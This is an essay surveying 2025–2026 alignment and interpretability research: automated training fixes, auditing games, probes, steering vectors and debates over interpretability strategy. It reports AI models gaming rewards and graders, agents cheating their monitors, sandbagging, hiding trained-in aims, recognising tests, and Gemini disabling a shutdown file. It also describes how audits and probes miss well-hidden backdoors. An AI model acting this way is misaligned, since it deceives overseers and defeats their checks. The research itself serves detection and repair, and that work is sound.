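AI can now do much of the work of reducing a harm that already has good tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and obedience to jailbreaks. The agents worked on open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

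Chen and colleagues scored a method by how much of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would have a geometric mean of 30%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%, so the agents could not do well by training for a single test. The agents never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

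For each failure, the best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and almost all of them also appeared in longer simulated conversations. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This is good evidence that optimising for varied tests can produce fixes that work beyond those tests, even if no one has first explained the failure.

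But the fixes were often partial. In two single runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. The methods for jailbreaks were also not purely behavioural, because they included editing a direction in the model's activations that affects refusals.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because each person submitted an idea without being able to test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result still shows how quickly a company can search for fixes once it has reliable tests.

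In one experiment with a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% for alignment, compared with 72% for the released model. Here Chen and colleagues also rejected any data that made the model more aware of being tested, which would have been a useful precaution in every experiment in this field.

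The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those that someone has already noticed, defined and built a benchmark for, and that are common enough to appear in a short test. Chen and colleagues mention failures that do not qualify because they are new, too rare to measure, or visible only when an agent works for days. They did not check whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Even a benchmark the agents have not seen can miss a cue like the fishing trip, because its writer did not know what was in the training data.

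Monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, a small example of the problem the agents were fixing. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

### Learning to please the grader

Højmark and colleagues studied a failure that ordinary tests are especially bad at detecting. One model might learn to do what its developers intend, while another might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, both models behave identically and get the same score, so further training doesn't favour either one. They behave differently when the grader is wrong or absent.

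To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described graders that reward finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to be honest.

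The models came from different stages of the reinforcement learning that produced o3's abilities, before any safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed that graders reward finishing the task and 24% of the time when it believed that they reward honesty, a gap of 16 percentage points. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. A model that followed OpenAI's leaders would have shown the opposite gap, because it would have broken its promise more often when the documents said the leaders wanted the task finished.

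To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. They also found that teaching a model to reward-hack made it much more responsive to graders in general, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. This fits Anthropic's finding that learning to cheat has effects beyond the tasks where the cheating happens.

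The measurements still have weaknesses. Fake documents can change more than one belief. In the early version of o3, both sets made promise-breaking less common than before, probably because honesty came up so often in both. The growth during training was stronger in some tests than in others, nearly all of which involved code.

Because these versions of o3 had received no safety training, the results don't show how the released model behaves. Safety training might have weakened its tendency to do whatever graders reward, or might only have taught it that graders reward honesty. The model would score well on an ordinary honesty test in either case. Repeating the experiment with the two sets of documents before and after safety training could help show which of these happened. This would not require reading the model's activations, but outside researchers would need the company's permission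 to fine-tune the model.

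## Whether looking inside models improves detection and repair

Safety training can leave a harmful behaviour in place when no test triggers it, and the model's activations might reveal it. Researchers can test this by giving the same task to investigators with and without access to the model's internals, but few studies do. More often, researchers show that an internal tool works without checking whether a few well-chosen questions would have worked too.

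### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, some researchers train a flaw into a model and others try to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known one in March 2025. They made up 52 biases for the reward models that score replies during training, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They trained a version of Claude on documents describing these biases, then trained it to exploit most of them. It also began exploiting some that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim.

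Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with a model. The three teams that had its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it messages, failed.

The winning teams had two advantages, though. They had a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's activations into many components, each meant to match one concept, and some of those components pointed to reward models. They could also search the training data, which contained many documents describing the biases. With only one losing team for comparison, the game can't show how much each advantage helped.

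In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested each tool separately, replacing the human auditors with an AI agent that could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The four copies with the same behaviour differed in their training. They learned the behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and then received either weaker or stronger training against confessing. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

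With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools did not use the target's internals. One had the target continue a raw text, another had it write the user's next message, and the third had it finish a reply that someone else had started. In all three, a helper model wrote many varied prompts. These tools raised the success rate to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the helper, the same methods did no better than chat, so most of the gain came from automating the search for good prompts.

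Internal tools helped only with the easier models. When a model had learned its behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Pushing the model's activations towards honesty did worst, cutting the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

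Even when an internal tool helped, prompting tools could work better. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed components related to regulation. With either of two prompting tools, it found this in 15. Another model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise, and no internal tool helped the agent detect this. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the invented users repeatedly said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

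This is fairly strong evidence against the internal tools as Sheshadri and colleagues implemented them, but weaker evidence against looking inside models in general. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and it sometimes failed to use the right clue when it had one. For example, on a model that cheated at programming tests, the sparse autoencoder picked out components for the format of competitive programming problems, but Haiku kept asking general questions about puzzles.

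A tool with more readable output might do better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Agents given these descriptions beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without the model's training data, which removes one of the doubts about the 2025 game. But the result covers only one misaligned model, and the gains in *AuditBench* disappeared when the type of training changed.

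Neither approach is reliable against a well-hidden behaviour. In the hardest quarter of *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. In another game, Taylor and colleagues (2025) had investigators look for *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. Conversation failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones well. Reading the activations was more promising but still not dependable. Training the models on a single correct demonstration of the task did restore their full performance. It sometimes improved honest models too, so it couldn't identify the sandbaggers. But a company that only wants to know what its model can do may not need to identify them.

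### Steering a model that recognises tests

The best-known case for looking inside a commercial model comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in September 2025. Anthropic wrote 100 scenarios designed to get a model to misbehave. In one, an AI assistant has been leaking its company's methods to students and can delete the evidence during a maintenance window, when the deletion won't be logged. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in none. But in more than 80% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 said that the situation looked like a test.

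To see how much this mattered, Anthropic used *steering vectors*, directions that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. Four of them came from pairs of short texts. The model read "The following is a fictional scenario" and then the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional", and the researchers subtracted one set of activations from the other:

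*v* = *h*(fictional) − *h*(real)

Here *h* is the activations at the last fragment of each sentence. While the model worked through a scenario, the researchers subtracted a multiple of *v* at every fragment of text:

*h* ← *h* − *αv*

The researchers chose the strength *α* by trial and error, making it large enough to have an effect but not so large that the model wrote nonsense. Ten more vectors came from a sparse autoencoder. Four of these were components that had become more active on such tests during training, including one for fake or suspicious content.

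All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Some also brought misbehaviour back, at rates of up to 8–9%, but most produced none or 1–5%. The 8% figure is the largest effect among 14 attempts, and it doesn't measure how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves when it thinks a situation is real. Because it comes from 100 scenarios, it is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, which is too imprecise to show that the steered model behaved better than Sonnet 4.

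Anthropic does not rank the sentence pairs against the sparse autoencoder's components, but both worked, and a sentence pair takes minutes to make. A plausible reason the simpler method worked well is that the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and could write a pair of sentences about it. A sparse autoencoder learns its components without being given a target concept, so it may split "this is a test" into fantasy, fiction and suspicious content, or lose part of it. Its advantage is in discovery, because it showed which concepts had grown more active during training before anyone had thought to write a sentence about them.

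The steering itself could also have caused the misbehaviour, since a hard enough push on the activations will damage any model. To check this, the researchers pushed just as hard along ten randomly chosen components and got no misbehaviour. General damage is therefore an unlikely explanation, at least for the autoencoder's vectors. The sentence-pair vectors had different strengths, so the random ones are not an exact control for them.

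A harder objection is that the model's sense of being tested may be entangled with its ethics, so that suppressing the first also weakens the second. Anthropic can't rule this out, although the sentence pairs it used don't mention anything good or bad. It also examined 1,000 answers that an earlier version of the model gave without steering. Even among those that didn't mention a test, activity in the test-related components predicted good behaviour slightly better than chance. In a set of scenarios about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero with steering. Most likely, Sonnet 4.5 had improved, but by less than its perfect score suggested.

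The cleanest check is to try steering on a model when researchers already know how it behaves outside tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently when they are being evaluated. In the paper that followed, one model had learned to add a type of annotation to its code only during evaluations. Hua and colleagues made a steering vector from the model as it was before this training. The vector got the trained model to write code as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. This shows that steering can work, though annotating code is very different from destroying evidence.

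Anthropic's reports from 2026 suggest that the problem is growing. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested and did not always put it into words. Its researchers found that suppressing this awareness in a Mythos model increased deception more than it had in other recent models. Written reasoning is becoming a worse guide too. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. If that continues, tools for looking inside models could become more valuable even without improving, because written reasoning will be less useful as an alternative. Outsiders can't easily check any of this because Anthropic keeps the weights secret.

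### Simple probes and sparse autoencoders

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. In its simplest form it is one weighted sum,

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

where training on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. In March 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind compared probes of this kind with sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. They trained on some kinds of message and tested on others, including jailbreaks. The simple probe was close to perfect, even on the new kinds. A classifier limited to a single autoencoder component couldn't even fit the examples it had trained on. One that combined several components could, but it coped less well with new kinds of message. Training the autoencoder on chat conversations closed about half the gap. The result helped to move the team away from its earlier, more ambitious programme.

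Another 2025 comparison, the AxBench benchmark, tested steering as well as detection, and sparse autoencoders did poorly at both. The best method for steering was to ask the model in the prompt, which doesn't use its internals.

DeepMind compared two ways of reading activations, so its result doesn't show that activations beat text. Much of the appeal of activations is that checking them takes little extra compute. The model produces them anyway, and a weighted sum adds almost nothing, which is why Anthropic's newer weapons filter uses them for its first check. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked individual neurons as detectors of harmful text without training on any labelled examples, so these detectors could be useful against a harm so new that nobody has collected examples of it. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually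 lost to trained classifiers.

### Repairing a model from the inside

A model that becomes broadly misaligned after training on insecure code is a good test for internal repair, because the ordinary remedies are known. In June 2025 OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after training on bad data of this kind. They found several components that had become more active. The most important one also responded to the speech of morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so they called it a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model reduced them.

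This suggested that training on bad code had caused the misalignment by strengthening a kind of character the model could already play. The feature also worked as an early warning. In some cases it became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the standard questions drew any misaligned answers.

The repair did not require the persona feature, though. The same researchers found that training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples returned it to normal. Dubiński and colleagues found that plain retraining can leave a little misalignment that appears only in response to a cue. Subtracting the feature might have prevented this too, if the cues work by activating it, but OpenAI's experiments came earlier and did not test such cues.

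*Persona vectors* do a similar job without a sparse autoencoder. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in the summer of 2025 with work on two small open models. They start from a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and have a language model write instructions that encourage or discourage it. The vector is then

*v* = average *h* in replies with the trait − average *h* in replies without it

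The further fine-tuning moved a model along *v*, the more of the trait it tended to show afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. To predict this before training, the researchers measured how much further along *v* each reply in a dataset lay than the reply the model would have written itself. Datasets with a high average were likely to teach the trait. This method flagged some examples that a language model screening the text had let through. It is one of the few cases where a method using model internals outperformed a behavioural one on the same task.

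Subtracting the vector after training reduced the trait but also damaged the model's general abilities. Adding it during training and removing it afterwards worked better. This method applies the idea behind inoculation prompting, using a vector instead of an instruction. An instruction is easier to make, but a user could type it by accident, which can't happen with a vector.

Backdoors are harder to repair this way. In 2024 Anthropic showed that a simple probe could detect almost perfectly when its sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. The researchers built the probe from generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, without needing to know the trigger. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues used the same questions to build a direction for 16 other backdoored models, then tried to switch the backdoors off by steering along it. This worked no better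 than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger. A signal that rises whenever a model misbehaves may be a symptom rather than a cause, like the extra heartbeats that encainide and flecainide suppressed.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. Anyone testing a steering vector should therefore read some of the written answers before reporting that it did no harm.

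### How internal explanations go wrong

Researchers usually test an explanation of a network's behavior by disabling the part thought to be responsible, but the result can mislead because other parts may compensate. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that when they disabled one layer of a language model, a later layer often made up for part of the loss. Suppose one component adds 10 points to the score of a harmful reply, and another adds 7 when the first is missing. Disabling the first lowers the score by only 3 points, so researchers may look elsewhere for the cause.

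Explanations can also describe something that isn't there. When researchers applied sparse autoencoders to networks with random weights, common overall interpretability scores for the components did not reliably distinguish these networks from trained ones. The random networks had learned nothing, so some of the apparent concepts must have come from patterns in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced written descriptions of activations that may also be false, because training rewards a description for allowing the activation to be rebuilt and does not directly reward it for being true. They therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

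These problems resemble the trouble with the miasma theory of disease, which was clear and satisfying and survived because it fitted most of what people saw. As with miasma, researchers can test the explanation by using it to predict something they haven't yet observed, and by comparing it with a control such as a random direction or an untrained network.

### Whether single neurons make sense

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and the standard explanation was that networks have too few neurons and so pack unrelated concepts together. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a misreading. As *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the new account, the neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars.

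Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a "pole". In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles seemed to have one main function and about 7% two related ones, while 2–4% remained unexplained. Many neurons that appear to mix unrelated concepts developed from a single one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The figures depend on what counts as one function, and Cammarata presents the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

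The follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer tests. When the researchers silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations among certain neurons of a newer Qwen model, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is fairly easy for a neuron that responds to, say, Colorado. In a more demanding test, they replaced the neuron's strong activations with a simulation based on its description, which recovered 73% of the performance that could be recovered after disabling the neuron.

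Other groups have reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that tracing a computation takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder components. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. In their example, a neuron adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John, so it would have baffled researchers who looked only at its inputs.

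Even if every neuron is readable, a network can use too many of them for anyone to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the silencing test on 23 open models and counted how many neurons each needed for a single fragment of text. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. *Media Monitor* also relays two sceptical responses to Cammarata. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be roughly right, since Hilton is talking about the whole computation and Cammarata about its parts.

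### Proving that nothing is there

A list of neurons can't assure a developer about to release a model that it contains no hidden behaviour. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, or 2.7 million poles. If Cammarata's estimate held there, 2–4% of the poles, or about 53,000 to 107,000, would be unexplained, and a backdoor might use only a few of them. A backdoor might also consist only of an unusual connection between ordinary neurons.

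In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient procedure can find by querying it. For certain simple kinds of network, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who can read every weight. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so well concealed, but the result rules out a general guarantee that inspecting a model will reveal its flaws. An internal audit is therefore best treated as one more test that will miss some problems. *AuditBench* is useful mainly because it measures the miss rate, which is currently high.

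### Access and mechanism

Most of the gains from looking inside models required access to their activations but not an understanding of how they compute their answers. A company can build a probe from labelled examples and a steering vector from two sentences, then judge both by their results. Chen's persona vectors predicted the effects of fine-tuning without researchers having to trace any circuits. OpenAI's persona feature gave a partial explanation of the cause, which made an early warning possible, but retraining fixed the model without that explanation.

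Work on *unlearning*, in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, may be the best example of understanding a mechanism helping with repair. Shone and Dunlap studied models that had supposedly forgotten how to carry out cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and changes in individual neurons helped show that the hiding worked like a backdoor. A developer who knows this can see why the fix is fragile and what a better one would have to change. But other researchers had already found, without this kind of analysis, that unlearning was shallow. In 2024 Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the lost abilities in one kind of unlearned model by fine-tuning it on ten unrelated examples.

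Understanding a model's mechanisms should help most where nobody can test its behaviour, such as when it gains a power it has never had before. There is little evidence so far on whether interpretability can provide that understanding for a leading model. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment came closest because it concerned behaviour that ordinary tests could not reach, but Anthropic acknowledged that it did not yet understand the mechanism behind the effect.

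## How researchers would divide the effort

A company cannot determine by experiment whether its next researcher should test models or try to explain them, and people who have worked on both problems for years disagree. Their judgement is some evidence, since they know about unpublished failures. It is weaker evidence than a trial, because forecasts about research are often wrong and most of these experts have something to gain. Dario Amodei, for example, runs Anthropic, which hopes to sell interpretability to industries that need explanations for decisions. An expert's opinion counts for more when it goes against their own earlier work, and two leading interpretability teams have moved away from their earlier approaches since 2025.

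### Understanding models before they become too powerful

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argued that behaviour cannot reliably reveal deceit, because a deceptive model will try to behave well. He compared questioning such a model to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody would rely on it. Amodei wants something like an MRI scan that would show a model's tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to correct any problems, and scan it again.

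Amodei expected such a scan within five to ten years, but thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Interpretability would then come too late. As a partial answer, he proposed restricting chip exports to China, which might give democracies a lead of one or two years, and using some of that lead to work on interpretability. Even two extra years would only move 2027 to 2029, and he expected the scan in 2030 at the earliest. But he added that every advance helps, so an imperfect scan would still be worth having.

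The best support for this view is that models have begun to recognise tests, sometimes without saying so. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used written descriptions of its activations to find cases where the model believed it was in a test but did not mention it, and confirmed these findings by other methods. Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

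*AuditBench* reports the most troubling result for Amodei. Internal tools failed on the models trained most strongly against confessing, which are the models where it matters most to his argument that the tools work. Anthropic had a similar disappointment with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of its report on the model, a team that included interpretability researchers spent 24 hours testing it before Anthropic's staff could use it as an agent. The team ran about 12 assessments in parallel and missed the most concerning behaviours. Yet when the model broke rules, its internals regularly showed signs of concealment that its written reasoning did not. Internal tools may currently be better at explaining incidents that people have already noticed than at finding new ones.

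Amodei also hoped that looking inside models would settle the argument over whether they are dangerous, because researchers could detect deceptive reasoning inside one. Some specialists in controlling untrusted models doubt this, because a government or a rival company may not accept a pattern of activations as proof when the model has done nothing wrong.

### Where Anthropic's 2027 goal stands

In the same essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. As of early December 2026, the company does not appear to have announced meeting or dropping this goal. The goal is not in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety targets with dates.

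The roadmap did contain a more modest target. In May 2026 Anthropic planned that by 1 October it would use interpretability findings to assess its models and check its methods on deliberately misaligned models. On 19 October it reported that all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It admitted that it had tested its safety arguments on misaligned models less than it intended, and it retired the target while it reconsidered which goals were useful.

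Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing uncertainty after incidents in its tests of hacking ability. This suggests that the company could not already detect most problems reliably, since the incidents should otherwise have changed its estimate less.

Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks, but over the past year had moved towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now investigates the causes of real incidents and looks for misbehaviour that models do not put into words. Anthropic evidently finds interpretability more useful than before, but has published nothing to suggest that it is close to the 2027 goal.

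### Whether models are too complex to explain

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) compares language models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. Similarly, few psychologists try to explain a decision neuron by neuron. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. If a paragraph could explain what they do, a much smaller model could probably do the same job. An explanation short enough for a person to follow must therefore leave a lot out, including, the essay argues, the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

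One of the essay's better examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months finding the components responsible for a single task. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those components accounted for less of the model's performance. inneratom-ai later found that larger models use more neurons for each fragment of text, which also fits the essay's argument.

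AI Frontiers supports some uses of model internals. It favours *representation engineering*, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and changes them, for example to make a model more honest. The steering vectors and persona vectors described earlier are tools of this kind. Developers can use them without knowing the mechanism, so the essay concludes that safety can advance even if mechanistic interpretability fails. Its author has worked on these methods and so also has an interest in favouring them.

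The argument about unusual cases also counts against representation engineering, because a persona vector is the difference between two averages, and averaging discards whatever is unusual about a single reply. The essay also assumes that a person must be able to hold the whole explanation in mind. AI agents can now write and check descriptions of individual neurons in bulk, and Tigges and colleagues found that such descriptions captured much of what those neurons do. This finding is the strongest challenge to the essay's argument, though it concerns the parts of a network and not how hundreds of thousands of them work together.

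Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives a general reply to this kind of pessimism. Biologists have not given up on studying systems that nobody designed, and a neural network should be easier to study because people built it and can observe every part. Potts compares AI researchers who see no need for theory to epidemiologists who see no need for genetics. The comparison is fair, but epidemiologists had good grounds for warning people about smoking decades before anyone showed how smoke damages the gene p53.

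Potts acknowledges that interpretability has not yet done much for safety, which weakens the case for it. For example, as far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or an activation to find or fix the problem with the flattering GPT-4o update. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the same episode supports interpretability, because OpenAI's tests revealed little about what its training was changing inside the model.

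Potts has the better reading of what happened, because an ordinary test for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem before release. Goodfire's point would be stronger for a problem OpenAI had not already discussed.

Potts, if responsible for a model's safety, would put most of the immediate effort into large, diverse teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. Potts would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, expecting behavioural tests to fail eventually as the stakes rose and attacks became more clever. Amodei would probably accept that plan, but not its order of priority. Potts also advises interpretability researchers to rely less on safety to justify their work, since it has already helped researchers design better models.

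### Judging interpretability by what it achieves

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make powerful models highly reliable, but he publicly gave up that view in May 2025. Amodei is right that behavioural tests have faults, but internal methods have serious faults too. Researchers who find no sign of deception in a network can't tell whether it is absent or they missed it, and their best tools still lose some of the information in the activations. Nanda therefore expects neither approach to be highly reliable against an AI much smarter than people. He recommends layering the methods, because a model that fools one may not fool another.

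The layers help less if they miss the same models. Suppose a behavioural test misses 20% of deceptive models and an internal probe misses 40%. If their failures are unrelated, only 8% of deceptive models will pass both. If the probe catches only models that the test also catches, 20% will pass, the same as with the test alone. *AuditBench* suggests that real cases are often closer to the second, since well-hidden behaviours evaded both kinds of tool.

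DeepMind's team then gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and turned to *pragmatic interpretability*, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They propose that a researcher start from a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from acting differently in tests, and choose a *proxy task*, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for that goal. The researcher tries the simplest methods first, including ones that do not look inside the model, and develops something more elaborate only if those fail.

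The team reached this view partly through its own mistakes. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they could rebuild a model's activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would make the tool useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda recalls learning little in the first half of that year. The team learned more once it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, and found that simple probes did better. It had relied on a surrogate outcome, the accuracy of the rebuilt activations, without checking what it predicted, which is a familiar mistake in medicine.

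An experiment on shutdown illustrates the new approach. Nanda and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve a series of maths problems on a computer. The model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished, and that it could disable the file that would shut it down. It sometimes did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by having to finish the problems and also accept a shutdown, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When they told it that the shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

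The researchers did not need to examine the model's activations, and a more elaborate study would have taken much longer. But the result only makes confusion the more likely explanation and doesn't prove it, because a model with a weak tendency to protect itself might also obey a clear enough order. The method also relied on written reasoning, which is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Judging a method by its score on a task is a further problem, because in some experiments retrained models passed ordinary tests but misbehaved when given a cue. Nanda and colleagues recognise this danger. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do very well on an easy benchmark and fail against real deception.

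Critics of the pragmatic approach worry instead that researchers will pursue task scores at the expense of understanding. Working with a model's internals takes extra time and equipment. If every such project has to beat a simple prompt, researchers will drop those that teach them something about the model but improve no score. The written descriptions of activations used on Opus 4.6 could be an example of the work they would keep. These descriptions help auditors, but they can be false, and nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which words.

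Nanda and colleagues reply that a proxy task can test understanding. A researcher who claims to know why a model lies can predict which small change to the prompt will stop the lying, then try that change. This reply answers much of the criticism but is less convincing about how ideas begin. Lindsey's team at Anthropic often explores without a task and uses one only at the end. It first tried to steer Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests out of curiosity about what would happen. *The Assistant Axis*, which found a direction that tracks how assistant-like a model is, began with a month or two of exploring the question "What is the Assistant?" The DeepMind team admires these projects but points out that Anthropic's researchers have early access to new models, where almost any exploration is likely to turn up something.

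DeepMind's researchers claim that one more researcher will probably do more good working on measurable safety problems than on full reverse-engineering, though they do not want everyone to abandon that work. They give particular weight to the possibility that human-level AI will arrive within two to five years, which would leave little time for slower work to produce results.

### Fixes that fail without warning

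Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older aim the same month, speaking only for himself. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) compares unexplained safety fixes to repairing a program by changing settings until it works again. The program may run for years or break the next day, and the person who changed the settings can't tell which. Someone who knows why a fix works can say which changes would break it. Gao thinks this matters especially because future AI will probably differ greatly from today's models, so researchers need knowledge that will still apply. The navy faced the same problem of extrapolation when it switched from lemons to limes.

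Gao can also point to progress. In 2022 researchers explained a simple piece of language-model behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 in all. Gao and colleagues trained small models in which few parts are connected, and explained behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A person can fully understand many of these circuits with a day's work. The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the researchers built a more readable model instead of explaining an existing one.

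Gao argues that researchers doing ambitious work can measure their progress. They can replace a model's real activations with ones simulated from their explanation and see how much worse the model performs. They can also disable everything outside a circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Tigges and colleagues have since run the first kind of test on individual neurons with fair success. But every existing method scored exactly zero on the strictest tests Gao could think of. Gao proposes a fully interpretable version of GPT-1 as the next milestone. GPT-1 dates from 2018 and is far less advanced than Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

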